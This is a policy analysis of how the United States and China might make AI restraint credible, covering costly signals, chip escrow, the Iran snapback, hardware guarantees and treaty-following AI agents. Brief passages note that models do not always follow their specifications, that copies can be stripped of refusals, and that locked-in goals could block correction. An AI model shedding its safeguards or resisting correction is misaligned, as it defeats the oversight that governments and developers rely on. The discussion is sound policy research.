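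Chinese interests are also an obstacle. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its leading companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. China's objection is partly about distrust, since a rival is more likely to exploit what it learns. But a government might guard its most valuable technology from any outsider, even one with a good record.

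Xi's position is difficult to judge. He has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, and at the Shenzhen gathering he urged coordination while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up nothing by making such appeals as long as the United States refuses. A joint limit might also suit China because American companies are ahead.

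Chinese distrust often concerns American motives more than whether the US will keep its promises. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back". Chip restrictions add to that suspicion even when they break no agreement, so keeping every promise would not remove it.

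Public statements cannot show how much of the problem is distrust. A president who doubts that China would comply may prefer to say that America will win, because that sounds stronger. A government that only wants to stay ahead may complain about cheating because that sounds more respectable.

Actions are ambiguous too. The chip restrictions of 16 November are consistent with a US determination to keep its lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But he had also spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce departments over chip limits, so the timing may have been due more to divisions within the government than to any intent to send Xi a message. China has ordered few H200 chips. Bessent says this is because it wants to develop its own, but Chinese buyers may also fear that Washington will change the rules again.

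A conditional offer would reveal more about whether distrust or a conflict of interest is the obstacle. Each leader could say which limits he would accept if inspectors could confirm that the other side was complying. If either refused even then, the obstacle would probably be a conflict of interest. If both accepted but could not agree on who should go first or what inspectors could see, distrust would be the more likely cause. The official statements from Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen contain no such offer.

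## Costly signals of restraint

A government whose promise nobody believes can support it by sacrificing money, freedom of action or reputation, which political scientists call sending a *costly signal*. The signal is persuasive only if a state that planned to break its word would be less willing to send it. China would therefore learn more if a government reported an embarrassing AI incident than if it attended another round of talks.

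### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that they would lose support for abandoning. They sink costs when they spend money at once, for instance by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later, which adds two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs.

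| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises never to use AI for a surprise attack |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A government builds an expensive laboratory for testing AI models |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A government pays for years of chip counts and inspections |
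| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A government keeps chips in a foreign country that can seize them after a breach |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Installments can have their own commitment problem, because the state may stop paying.

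Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that country X had threatened war unless country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
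| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it (a "reducible" cost). For the other kinds, a low cost was no better than none, perhaps because a weak signal suggests a lack of resolve. But the four no-cost versions describe the same threat, and their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording evidently affected the answers, and part of the rise for reducible costs is due to their low rating at no cost.

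### Why promises are harder to back than threats

Quek's respondents judged a threat, not a promise. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that promises are harder to make believable than threats, because a rising state that cooperates may be doing so only while it is weak, whereas one that threatens to fight will be even more willing to fight once it is stronger.

Signaling restraint also hurts honest states more than signaling resolve does. A state that really will fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, and the weapons it buys to show resolve are useful if war comes. But a peaceful state that limits its weapons becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including countries outside the deal. If the United States capped its military AI to reassure China, it would also be weaker against Russia. Honest states may therefore send only small signals, which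 dishonest states can copy without giving up much.

### A model of restraint under a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's signalling model to AI. State A expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and state B could attack before that happens. The model has four steps:

1. A is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which, but B has only an estimate.
2. A sends a signal that costs it an amount m.
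3. B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack, which costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If B has held back, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It costs B an amount V_B, which is more than c.

In an invented example, each side loses 10 in an attack. If A exploits B, B loses 100, and A gains 40 if it is aggressive or 0 if it is restrained. The table gives the payoffs for an aggressive A.

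| Kind of cost | B attacks | A exploits its lead | A leaves its lead unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −10 | 40 − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −10 − m | 40 − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −10 | 40 − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | −10 − m | 40 − m | 0 |

Suppose state B will attack state A unless A burns some money. If A is restrained, it would burn at most 10, because the attack would cost it 10. If A is aggressive, it would burn up to 50, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and lets it gain 40 later. An aggressive state would therefore pay any amount that a restrained state would, so B could learn nothing from the payment. Patell and Guest prove that this holds for sunk and installment costs in general.

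According to *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a state making a threat can burn very little money and still convey the same information as a larger payment would, if it commits itself in advance to a rule through a law or an automated algorithm. Sufficiently large audience costs still work better. This method is unlikely to help with promises of restraint, because a government that planned to exploit its lead would hardly adopt a rule that exposed the plan.

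If A incurs a penalty only when it exploits its lead, a penalty above 40 makes even an aggressive A better off leaving the lead unused, so B has no reason to attack. B still doesn't know which type it faces, since both types accept the penalty and behave the same way afterwards, but its decision no longer depends on knowing.

A deposit of more than 40 that A recovers by keeping its word has the same effect. But in the model, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway, so a betrayed A would lose more than 50 instead of 10. A real agreement would need to return the deposit in that case, or few governments would pay it.

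Patell and Guest found one situation in which a penalty does reveal A's type. An aggressive A might fear that if it doesn't use its lead, B will catch up and take revenge. If A would rather be attacked now than face that, and the penalty is at least 50, A will refuse the penalty and accept the war. B then learns that A is aggressive, but only by having to fight.

The same reasoning applies to a cap on AI if the last step is choosing whether to break it. A loss that a government would suffer by leaving the deal shows more about whether it will stay than money it spends on safety research before signing, which shows little.

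### Who would collect the penalty

In the model, A always pays the penalty it has agreed to. This is doubtful if A has just become strong enough to overpower everyone else and no longer needs their cooperation. A fine that looks enormous today might also be trivial to a country whose economy AI had greatly expanded.

Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by breaking the promise, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of prospering alongside other countries. They doubt this loss alone would be enough to make it keep the promise. The power shift therefore weakens the penalty for breaking the promise just when an aggressive state has most to gain from doing so.

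A change of type causes a separate difficulty. Suppose that a restrained A has a probability p of becoming aggressive before the final step, and would then exploit its lead. B expects to lose pV_B by waiting and c by attacking, so it holds back only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

In the example, the limit is 10 percent. If A had a 3 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the fourth year, before Plan A's pause ended.

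Patell and Guest overstate this problem when they extend it to tied hands. A penalty of more than 40 would also deter a new aggressive leader, unless he valued the lead more highly than the model assumes. The problem mainly arises when B relies on evidence about the current leaders' intentions. For a long agreement, a penalty that applies to every future president or party secretary is therefore worth more than proof that the present one is sincere, provided that someone can still collect the penalty.

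### What a bad record changes

A state with a history of broken promises starts with less trust. If B learns nothing from A's signal, it has to rely on its earlier estimate of whether A is restrained. In the example, waiting is the better choice for B only if B is at least 90 percent sure that A is restrained, and few governments with a bad record would meet that standard.

A bad record also leaves a state with less reputation to lose. Suppose a state would gain 40 by exploiting its lead. If it had a clean record and would lose 30 in reputation, other penalties worth a little over 10 would be enough to deter it. If past breaches had reduced the value of its reputation to 5, the other penalties would have to exceed 35. The state would then need to offer more collateral that others could take, such as money or chips.

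In one sense, a distrusted state has the most to gain from a costly signal, because it has so much trust to recover. Suppose 60 percent of restrained states would send a certain signal, but only 10 percent of aggressive ones would. The table shows how the signal would change a rival's estimate of the probability that the sender is restrained.

| Before the signal | After the signal | Gain in percentage points | Does it reach 90 percent? |
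|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 70% | 42 | No |
| 70% | 93% | 23 | Yes |
| 90% | 98% | 8 | It already had |

The most distrusted state gains the most trust from a signal of restraint, but it still gets attacked. To prevent this, it would need to send a second, equally informative signal, and its rival might attack before it does. The calculation also assumes that aggressive states are reluctant to send the signal, which is not necessarily true of a costly gesture.

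Kydd (2000) is more optimistic. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In his two-round game, each state can cooperate or defect in a small deal and then in a larger one. The small deal has to be valuable enough that a hostile state defects for the immediate gain, but not so valuable that a peaceful state is afraid to cooperate. According to Kydd, such a deal exists however little the states trust each other.

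The range of workable sizes for a first deal narrows as trust falls. With the example payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), a state that gives its partner a 20 percent chance of being peaceful needs a first deal worth 40 to 67 percent of the second. At 10 percent trust, the range is 20 to 25 percent, and at 5 percent trust it is only 10 to 11 percent. No government could estimate the value of an AI agreement that precisely.

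Yoder and Haynes also tested Kydd's game in a laboratory. Peaceful players identified each other best when the first stakes were intermediate, as he predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in theory. Low initial trust substantially reduced cooperation between peaceful players, although in theory it should not have mattered. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups revised their first impressions of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did, so officials advising a president may be even harder to persuade than individual players.

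The best historical support for the idea that a distrusted state can earn trust through costly signals is the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, the case to which Kydd applies his theory. The Soviet Union had lied about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but by withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe it gave up positions that an expansionist government would have wanted to keep. Americans also began to trust Gorbachev partly because of his reforms at home. The Soviet Union continued its secret biological weapons programme throughout, which shows that a state can send a convincing signal about its general aims while cheating on a particular agreement.

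Kydd's conclusion differs from Patell and Guest's mainly because of what a hostile state gives up by waiting. In Kydd's game, a hostile state that cooperates gives up a gain it could have had at once, whereas in Patell and Guest's model it has nothing to exploit until it has a lead, so it loses nothing by waiting.

A more informative AI signal would therefore sacrifice an advantage the state already has. For example, if American AI systems found flaws in the software that runs China's power grid, the United States could report them to China. An aggressive American government would lose a weapon, while a restrained one would lose little. The signal would still fail if the later prize were large enough for an aggressive state to make the same sacrifice. In the numerical example, such a state would give up anything worth up to 50 to reach the final step safely.

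### A package for the near term

Patell and Guest propose several assurance measures that the United States could begin without major technical breakthroughs. These measures would not cap AI development.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeat its assurances in regular talks and find out whether rivals believe them | Statements cost almost nothing |
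| Model specifications | Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how AI models should behave | Models do not always follow them, and developers can change them |
| Personnel | Appoint officials with a record of caution about using force | Their successors may think differently |
| Oversight of secret programmes | Tell more members of Congress about weapons developed with AI | Rivals may conclude that such weapons are close |
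| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Presidents have interpreted similar limits narrowly |

The most worrying AI weapons would probably belong to *special access programmes*, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive some of the normal reporting for these programmes and inform only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest propose banning such waivers for weapons developed with AI. They also propose that the department declare it would use these weapons only in response to aggression.

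Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally stop within 60 days. Government lawyers have found ways around the limits, arguing in 2011 that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and in 2018 that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

Stronger laws could also fail to cover an AI attack unless Congress wrote them with one in mind. A 2014 bill would have required consultation about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An automated first strike might involve no troops and be over in hours. Covert operations have their own exemptions, some of which could keep most members of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest closing these exemptions and setting a firm deadline for notification.

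Only the legal changes would bind a later president, so they offer the best protection if a less cooperative one takes office. They are also the hardest to obtain. The 2014 bill failed, as did broader attempts in 2021 and 2023. Even if a law passed, it would only guarantee Congress a chance to object, and Congress might approve of exploiting a lead over China. Appointments and diplomacy are much easier, but they are mostly evidence about the people currently in charge.

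Patell and Guest think no single measure is enough, but several together might be. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, they think credible restraint would require a major political effort and technical breakthroughs. They also discuss assets held in escrow, weapons that cannot fire first, and automatic penalties, which are more speculative.

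State A's signals of restraint are more likely to prevent an attack by its rival, B, if B is uncertain whether A will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is aggressive. If B is sure A will gain the advantage, its expected loss is 40 from waiting and 10 from attacking, so A's signals would have to reduce the 40 percent to 10 to prevent an attack. If B instead sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that A would be the one to get it, its expected loss from waiting falls to 10, the same as from attacking. Reducing the chance that A is aggressive from 40 to 35 percent would then make waiting the better choice.

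This seems accurate for now, while governments disagree about whether a decisive advantage is possible. But if AI progress persuaded B that the advantage was real and close, modest measures would no longer be enough, so the United States would do better to begin the slow legal changes while rivals are still unsure.

### When a signal sends the wrong message

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applied the four kinds of signal to AI before Patell and Guest did. Published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, it examines military AI, companies' decisions about releasing language models, and American support for "democratic AI", which builds in protections for privacy and civil liberties.

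Some of their examples would do little to reassure a rival. They count investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, as a reducible cost. But a developer benefits from understanding its models whether or not it keeps a promise, so the investment is weak evidence of its intentions towards other countries. Their warnings about misunderstanding are more useful. Governments and companies can send signals without meaning to, and a company and a foreign government may see the cost of an action differently.

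*The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Giving up potential sales looks like a costly signal of caution, but a Chinese official could just as reasonably conclude that an American company had built a powerful hacking tool and was sharing it with its partners.

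Yoder points out that states have reason to exploit this kind of ambiguity. A state with hostile aims will blame its unfriendly acts on an issue its rival cares little about, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. The rival knows this and may distrust an innocent explanation. China's suspicions about the purpose of American chip controls are an example.

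Prior beliefs make misreading more likely. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) argue in *The Price of Peace* that people tend to accept signals that fit their existing views and dismiss those that don't. An official who already believes that Washington wants to contain China may see an American concession as a trick, however much Washington gives up. This is another reason why a distrusted state cannot restore its reputation through concessions alone.

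CSET recommends that governments rehearse signals with allies and competitors in tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis. Each side could then learn how the other would interpret an action before actually taking it. Xiao Qian's proposal for Chinese-American exercises on AI risks would let the two governments try this.

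## Escrow and automatic penalties

A penalty is easier to collect when someone else already holds what the state would lose. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, illustrated this with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve. The kidnapper would like to free his prisoner but expects him to go to the police, and the prisoner cannot prove that he won't. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses this example to introduce the *hostage*, something valuable that a party puts at risk to back a promise. A sum of money put at risk in this way is a *bond*.

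Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea of hostages to business. He distinguished credible commitments, which are usually reciprocal and protect a relationship that both sides want, from threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. Like other penalties for a breach, a hostage can deter even a state that its rival distrusts, so it suits a state with a record of broken deals.

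### How large the deposit must be

Better inspection reduces the deposit needed to deter cheating. Suppose a state would gain 40 by cheating and others would catch it 80 percent of the time. If it has deposited D, it expects to lose 0.8D by cheating, so the deposit deters it only if 0.8D is more than 40, or D is more than 50. If others would catch it only 40 percent of the time, D must be more than 100.

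An honest state may also lose its deposit by mistake. If that happens with probability f, it loses fD on average, and the deposit D has to exceed 40/(0.8 − f).

| Chance that an honest state loses its deposit | Deposit must exceed | Average cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 5% | 53 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 57 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 67 | 13.3 |

An honest state that values the agreement at 10 would refuse the deposit in the last row, and any smaller deposit would fail to deter a cheat. No deposit works in this example once the error rate passes 16 percent. Raub similarly finds that a hostage can be too valuable to post, but only when the owner might lose it without having cheated.

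The deposit could go to the victim as compensation. Raub reports that in experiments this strongly increases trust. But a state that would receive its rival's deposit has a reason to accuse the rival falsely, so between rivals it is probably safer to destroy the deposit or give it to a third party.

### Chips held abroad

In *escrow*, a third party holds assets that the owner forfeits if it breaks a deal. Hostile states have used escrow before. In January 1981 Algeria's central bank held nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets in escrow until Iran freed the Americans it had taken captive at the US embassy.

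Patell and Guest suggest using computing power as the deposit in an AI agreement. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement in which a neutral state or international body controls a data centre and both rivals monitor it. Nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both rivals. The data centre's main purpose would be to check compliance, but they note that it would also give the rivals more to lose by leaving the agreement.

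If the United States deposited money and got it back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break its promise the next day. A deposit of chips avoids this problem because the United States could keep using them while they were abroad, so they could stay there indefinitely. As an alternative, Patell and Guest suggest returning the deposit a set time after the United States reaches a certain level of AI. Its rivals would then have that long to catch up or negotiate.

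The right size for a deposit is harder to settle. A deposit could become trivial as AI enriches its owner, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. But a promise to increase the deposit can also be broken. The 1981 settlement also required Iran to refill a fund for paying American claims whenever it dropped below $500 million, and from late 1992 Iran failed to do so.

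Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit, because losing them also reduces what a state can do with its lead. For example, if state A has 100 units of computing power, state B has 40, and A keeps 60 of its units abroad, A would forfeit those 60 by reneging and be left with 40, the same as B. Negotiators could therefore choose the size of the deposit by the balance of computing power that would remain after forfeiture, without agreeing on what dominance is worth. A would have to keep adding to the deposit as it built more chips, and B would need to know that A had no hidden ones. The country holding the chips also could not confiscate a trained model that A had copied and could run at home.

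A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest offer a partial answer. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the host at the same moment. This is harder, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might manage it.

It is also unclear who could hold the deposit. The host would have to be willing to punish a superpower, but it might prefer to keep collecting rent and avoid retaliation. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar, which was to release it for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to block Iran's access. China would therefore have reason to distrust a holder that was an American ally.

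Harack and colleagues would spread facilities across several neutral countries so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down. They think construction could start immediately, but no publicly known method would make such a site secure against a capable state's hackers. Each rival might also insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the site, and a false alarm could then destroy the deposit.

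### Deposits from both sides

Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals move computing power to neutral territory gradually and in step. Neither would have to make a large deposit first, and each could stop if the other did. This would suit two governments that each remember the other's broken promises. However, if both deposited the same number of chips, the side with fewer chips would be hurt more. Depositing the same percentage would be fairer, but the side with more chips would still have more left at home.

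The rivals could also hold each other's chips instead of using a neutral host. This is riskier, because a state that reneged could seize its rival's deposit. Suppose each state deposits chips worth D to it, cheating brings 40, and captured chips are worth half as much to the captor as to the owner. A state that cheats openly then gains 40 + 0.5D and forfeits D, so each deposit must exceed 80, compared with 40 under a neutral host. If captured chips kept their full value, they would fully offset the cheater's lost deposit, and no deposit would be large enough to deter cheating. Rivals that hold each other's chips should therefore make them unusable without the owner's keys.

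A licensing system could have the same effect without moving any chips. Each country's chips would need regular permission from the other country to keep running, so a state that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, which also relies on mutual vulnerability. They warn that a lock on a whole rack of chips may be easy to bypass, while one built into the chip could be very difficult to remove.

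Two-way deposits would make escrow easier to accept, and if either side feared the other's next leader, that leader would also have something to lose. But a side that gained a decisive advantage could still take back its own chips by force and keep its rival's.

### The snapback rule in the Iran deal

A deposit deters a state only if the state expects to lose it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that nobody had predicted the freeze. A penalty that takes effect automatically should be easier to predict.

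The best-known example is the *snapback* in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a rule that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. The deal and Resolution 2231, which endorsed it, set out these steps:

1. **Complaint.** A participant that thought another was breaking the deal took the matter to a joint commission. Foreign ministers or an advisory board could then consider it. The process was meant to last about five weeks.
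2. **Notification.** If the complaint remained unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". This started a 30-day clock.
3. **Vote.** The Council had to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. **Default.** If the resolution failed, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions returned at the end of the 30 days. They did not apply retroactively to contracts that complied with the deal.
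5. **Iran's response.** Iran stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.
6. **Expiry.** The rule was to lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted.

Russia or China can normally veto sanctions, but under the third step a veto could only block relief, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back alone. An accusation was enough to trigger the punishment because no court or inspector had to confirm the violation, although Patell and Guest describe the punishment as following automatically from evidence.

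In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal. It declared the sanctions restored anyway, and nearly every other government ignored the declaration. Even this automatic penalty depended on other governments agreeing that it had been validly triggered.

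Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then Iran was far over the deal's limits, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy these conditions. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received only four votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

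Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. In September 2026, a day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Council, governments tried to revive the Council's sanctions committee for Iran. Russia and China opposed this too (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, they vetoed a proposal to keep the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, which eleven members had supported and on which two had abstained (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired the previous October and that the Council had no further business with Iran's nuclear programme.

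Russia and China's vetoes ended the Security Council's mandate for independent monitoring (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), but the sanctions remain in force (i24NEWS, 2026, *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran*). The snapback worked as its drafters intended, since two permanent members could not stop it. But the drafters had made only the return of sanctions automatic. Monitoring still needed a new vote, and enforcement needed governments that accepted the sanctions existed. An automatic penalty in an AI agreement would have to include its own monitoring and budget.

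It is less clear whether the snapback deterred Iran. Iran stayed within the limits while it still had sanctions relief to lose, and exceeded them only after the United States left the deal. Once American sanctions had removed most of that relief, the threat of further UN sanctions was much weaker. The expiry date also did some harm, because the Europeans had to use the snapback by October 2025 or lose it, even if the timing was bad for diplomacy.

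### What the snapback did for Iran

The snapback rule did not protect Iran against the US withdrawal it feared. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it forfeited nothing under the rule. As a participant, Iran could have complained to the Security Council, but the only penalty its complaint could trigger was the return of sanctions on Iran itself. Iran's protection came from the right it claimed to stop complying and the enrichment capacity it had kept.

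An AI agreement would need to penalize a breach by either side. If China accepted limits in return for access to American chips, a Chinese breach could end that access, and an American breach could release to China chips or money that the United States had placed in escrow. A rule that only restored American export controls would repeat the flaw in the Iran deal by penalizing only one side, and China could not rely on the agreement after the next American election.

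The choice of what triggers the penalty would matter as much. If one party's accusation were enough to start the penalty process, the process would be hard to block but easy to abuse. If both rivals had to agree that a breach had occurred, the guilty one would refuse. A panel of inspectors would be a compromise, but its members would then face the pressure that now falls on diplomats.

### Penalties built into machines

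Some researchers would rather build the restriction or penalty into the technology, so that nobody could block it when the time came.

| Device | What it would do | Closest thing in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | An AI chip proves what it has computed, or refuses forbidden work | Security modules in commercial chips |
| Active shields | A weapon works only after an enemy has attacked | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons |
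| Automatic degradation | A state's own assets shut down if it attacks first | The snapback, a legal version |
| Treaty-following AI | An AI agent refuses orders that would break a treaty | Models that developers train to follow a written specification |

**Hardware-enabled guarantees** are the most developed of these ideas. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a security processor in a tamper-resistant case on each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders that a training run had stayed under a cap, or block a run that would exceed it.

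A rival would first have to believe that the processor's design had no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rivals could design the processor together, justifying each choice to one another. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then cheat through its own processor alone, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip from working.

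The rival would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and the same calculation gives 99 percent for 5,000. But a single tampered device would have only a one in a thousand chance of being caught, and one may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Sampling is therefore better at preventing large-scale secret training than at preventing theft.

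Chips outside the system are a further weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, governments could still control known chips, but finding hidden ones would become intractable. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring the relevant chip factories and registering every powerful AI chip with an international body. They expect national governments to require the technology for their own purposes first and extend it to an international agreement later.

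Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so it will not support an agreement signed soon. The parties would also have to decide who may change the rules. A fixed cap could become too loose as training methods improve, or block harmless work. If several parties had to approve every licence or update, each would have a veto, and an unrelated dispute could shut down chips that hospitals and banks depend on.

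The engineer Eric Drexler wrote in 1987 about **active shields**, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A missile might fire only after sensors confirmed an attack, or switch itself off when it entered a rival's airspace. Nuclear powers already fit some warheads with locks against unauthorised launch, but these stop only a rogue officer, not a government that wants to attack.

A rival would be reassured only if it knew that the limits were real, that the owner could not remove them, and that most of the owner's arsenal had them. The owner might also fool the sensors into detecting an attack that never happened. An enemy could hide a real attack from the sensors, leaving the weapons locked when the owner needed them. Patell and Guest add that each side would push for criteria it secretly knew how to manipulate. They consider geographical limits more practical, because a weapon only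 has to determine its location, not who started a war. Such limits exist in civilian drones, but no government could yet prove to a rival that its missiles had them.

Under **automatic degradation**, a switch might cut the power to a state's military data centres if sensors detected that the state had attacked first. The rival would have to believe that the state had not disabled the switch or built a second set of machines without one. The rival would also want the damage to come quickly enough to matter, while the state would prefer a temporary lock to permanent destruction.

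False triggers are the greatest danger here. Suppose a state has a 1 percent chance of launching a first strike in a given year. The sensors would detect 90 percent of real strikes and have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) = 48 percent.

More than half of all shutdowns would punish a state that had done nothing, and an enemy that could fake an alarm could disarm that state before attacking. A human check would reduce this risk, but a state about to dominate all others might use the check to cancel the penalty. Patell and Guest leave open which danger is worse. For an ordinary cap on AI, where a week's delay would rarely be fatal, a human check seems clearly better. No working system of this kind is publicly known.

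**Treaty-following AI** agents, proposed by Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) in *Treaty-Following AI*, would obey their government except where an order would breach a designated treaty. A treaty could, for instance, forbid agents to attack a rival's power grid or conduct uncontrolled AI research. Such a treaty might be less intrusive because inspectors would not need to read every instruction. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies.

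A rival would need to know which model a government was running and whether anyone had retrained it. Patell and Guest note that someone with a copy of a model can often remove its refusals easily. A government could also keep an unrestricted model alongside the compliant one. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that even very capable AI systems could reliably verify each other's intentions if their workings were opaque. She considers having the parties jointly build a more powerful system to check commitments, but acknowledges that it could cost more than the cooperation was worth.

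Maas and Olasunkanmi think the idea is becoming more feasible because of leading models' legal reasoning, though they accept that technical problems remain. Training an agent to follow a treaty does not guarantee that it will, and the same is true of model specifications. The agents would also have to interpret vague treaty wording, either by the ordinary rules of treaty law or through a special tribunal.

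If the training worked too well, a mistake could become permanent. Agents that help build new AI systems would have to pass the restriction on, or a government could evade the treaty with its next model. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could lock in a bad principle just as firmly, and that developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals to prevent accidents. A treaty could let its members amend the text that the agents follow, but a government that feared being outvoted or pressured into an amendment would then have less reason to rely on the treaty.

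## Inspection, enforcement and institutional lock-in

Nobody can fairly collect a penalty without first establishing a breach. The R Street Institute doubts that inspectors could establish one for AI, because it sees "no equivalent of naval tonnage" to measure. Counting a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, reveals little about what the model can do. A research programme that obeyed a treaty would also look the same as one that broke it.

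McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which rival states are unlikely to grant. Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control but accept part of the objection. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and no comparable test would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

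### What inspectors could count

These critics are right that nobody can measure an AI system's abilities the way a port official measures a ship, but a treaty could limit what goes into the system. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

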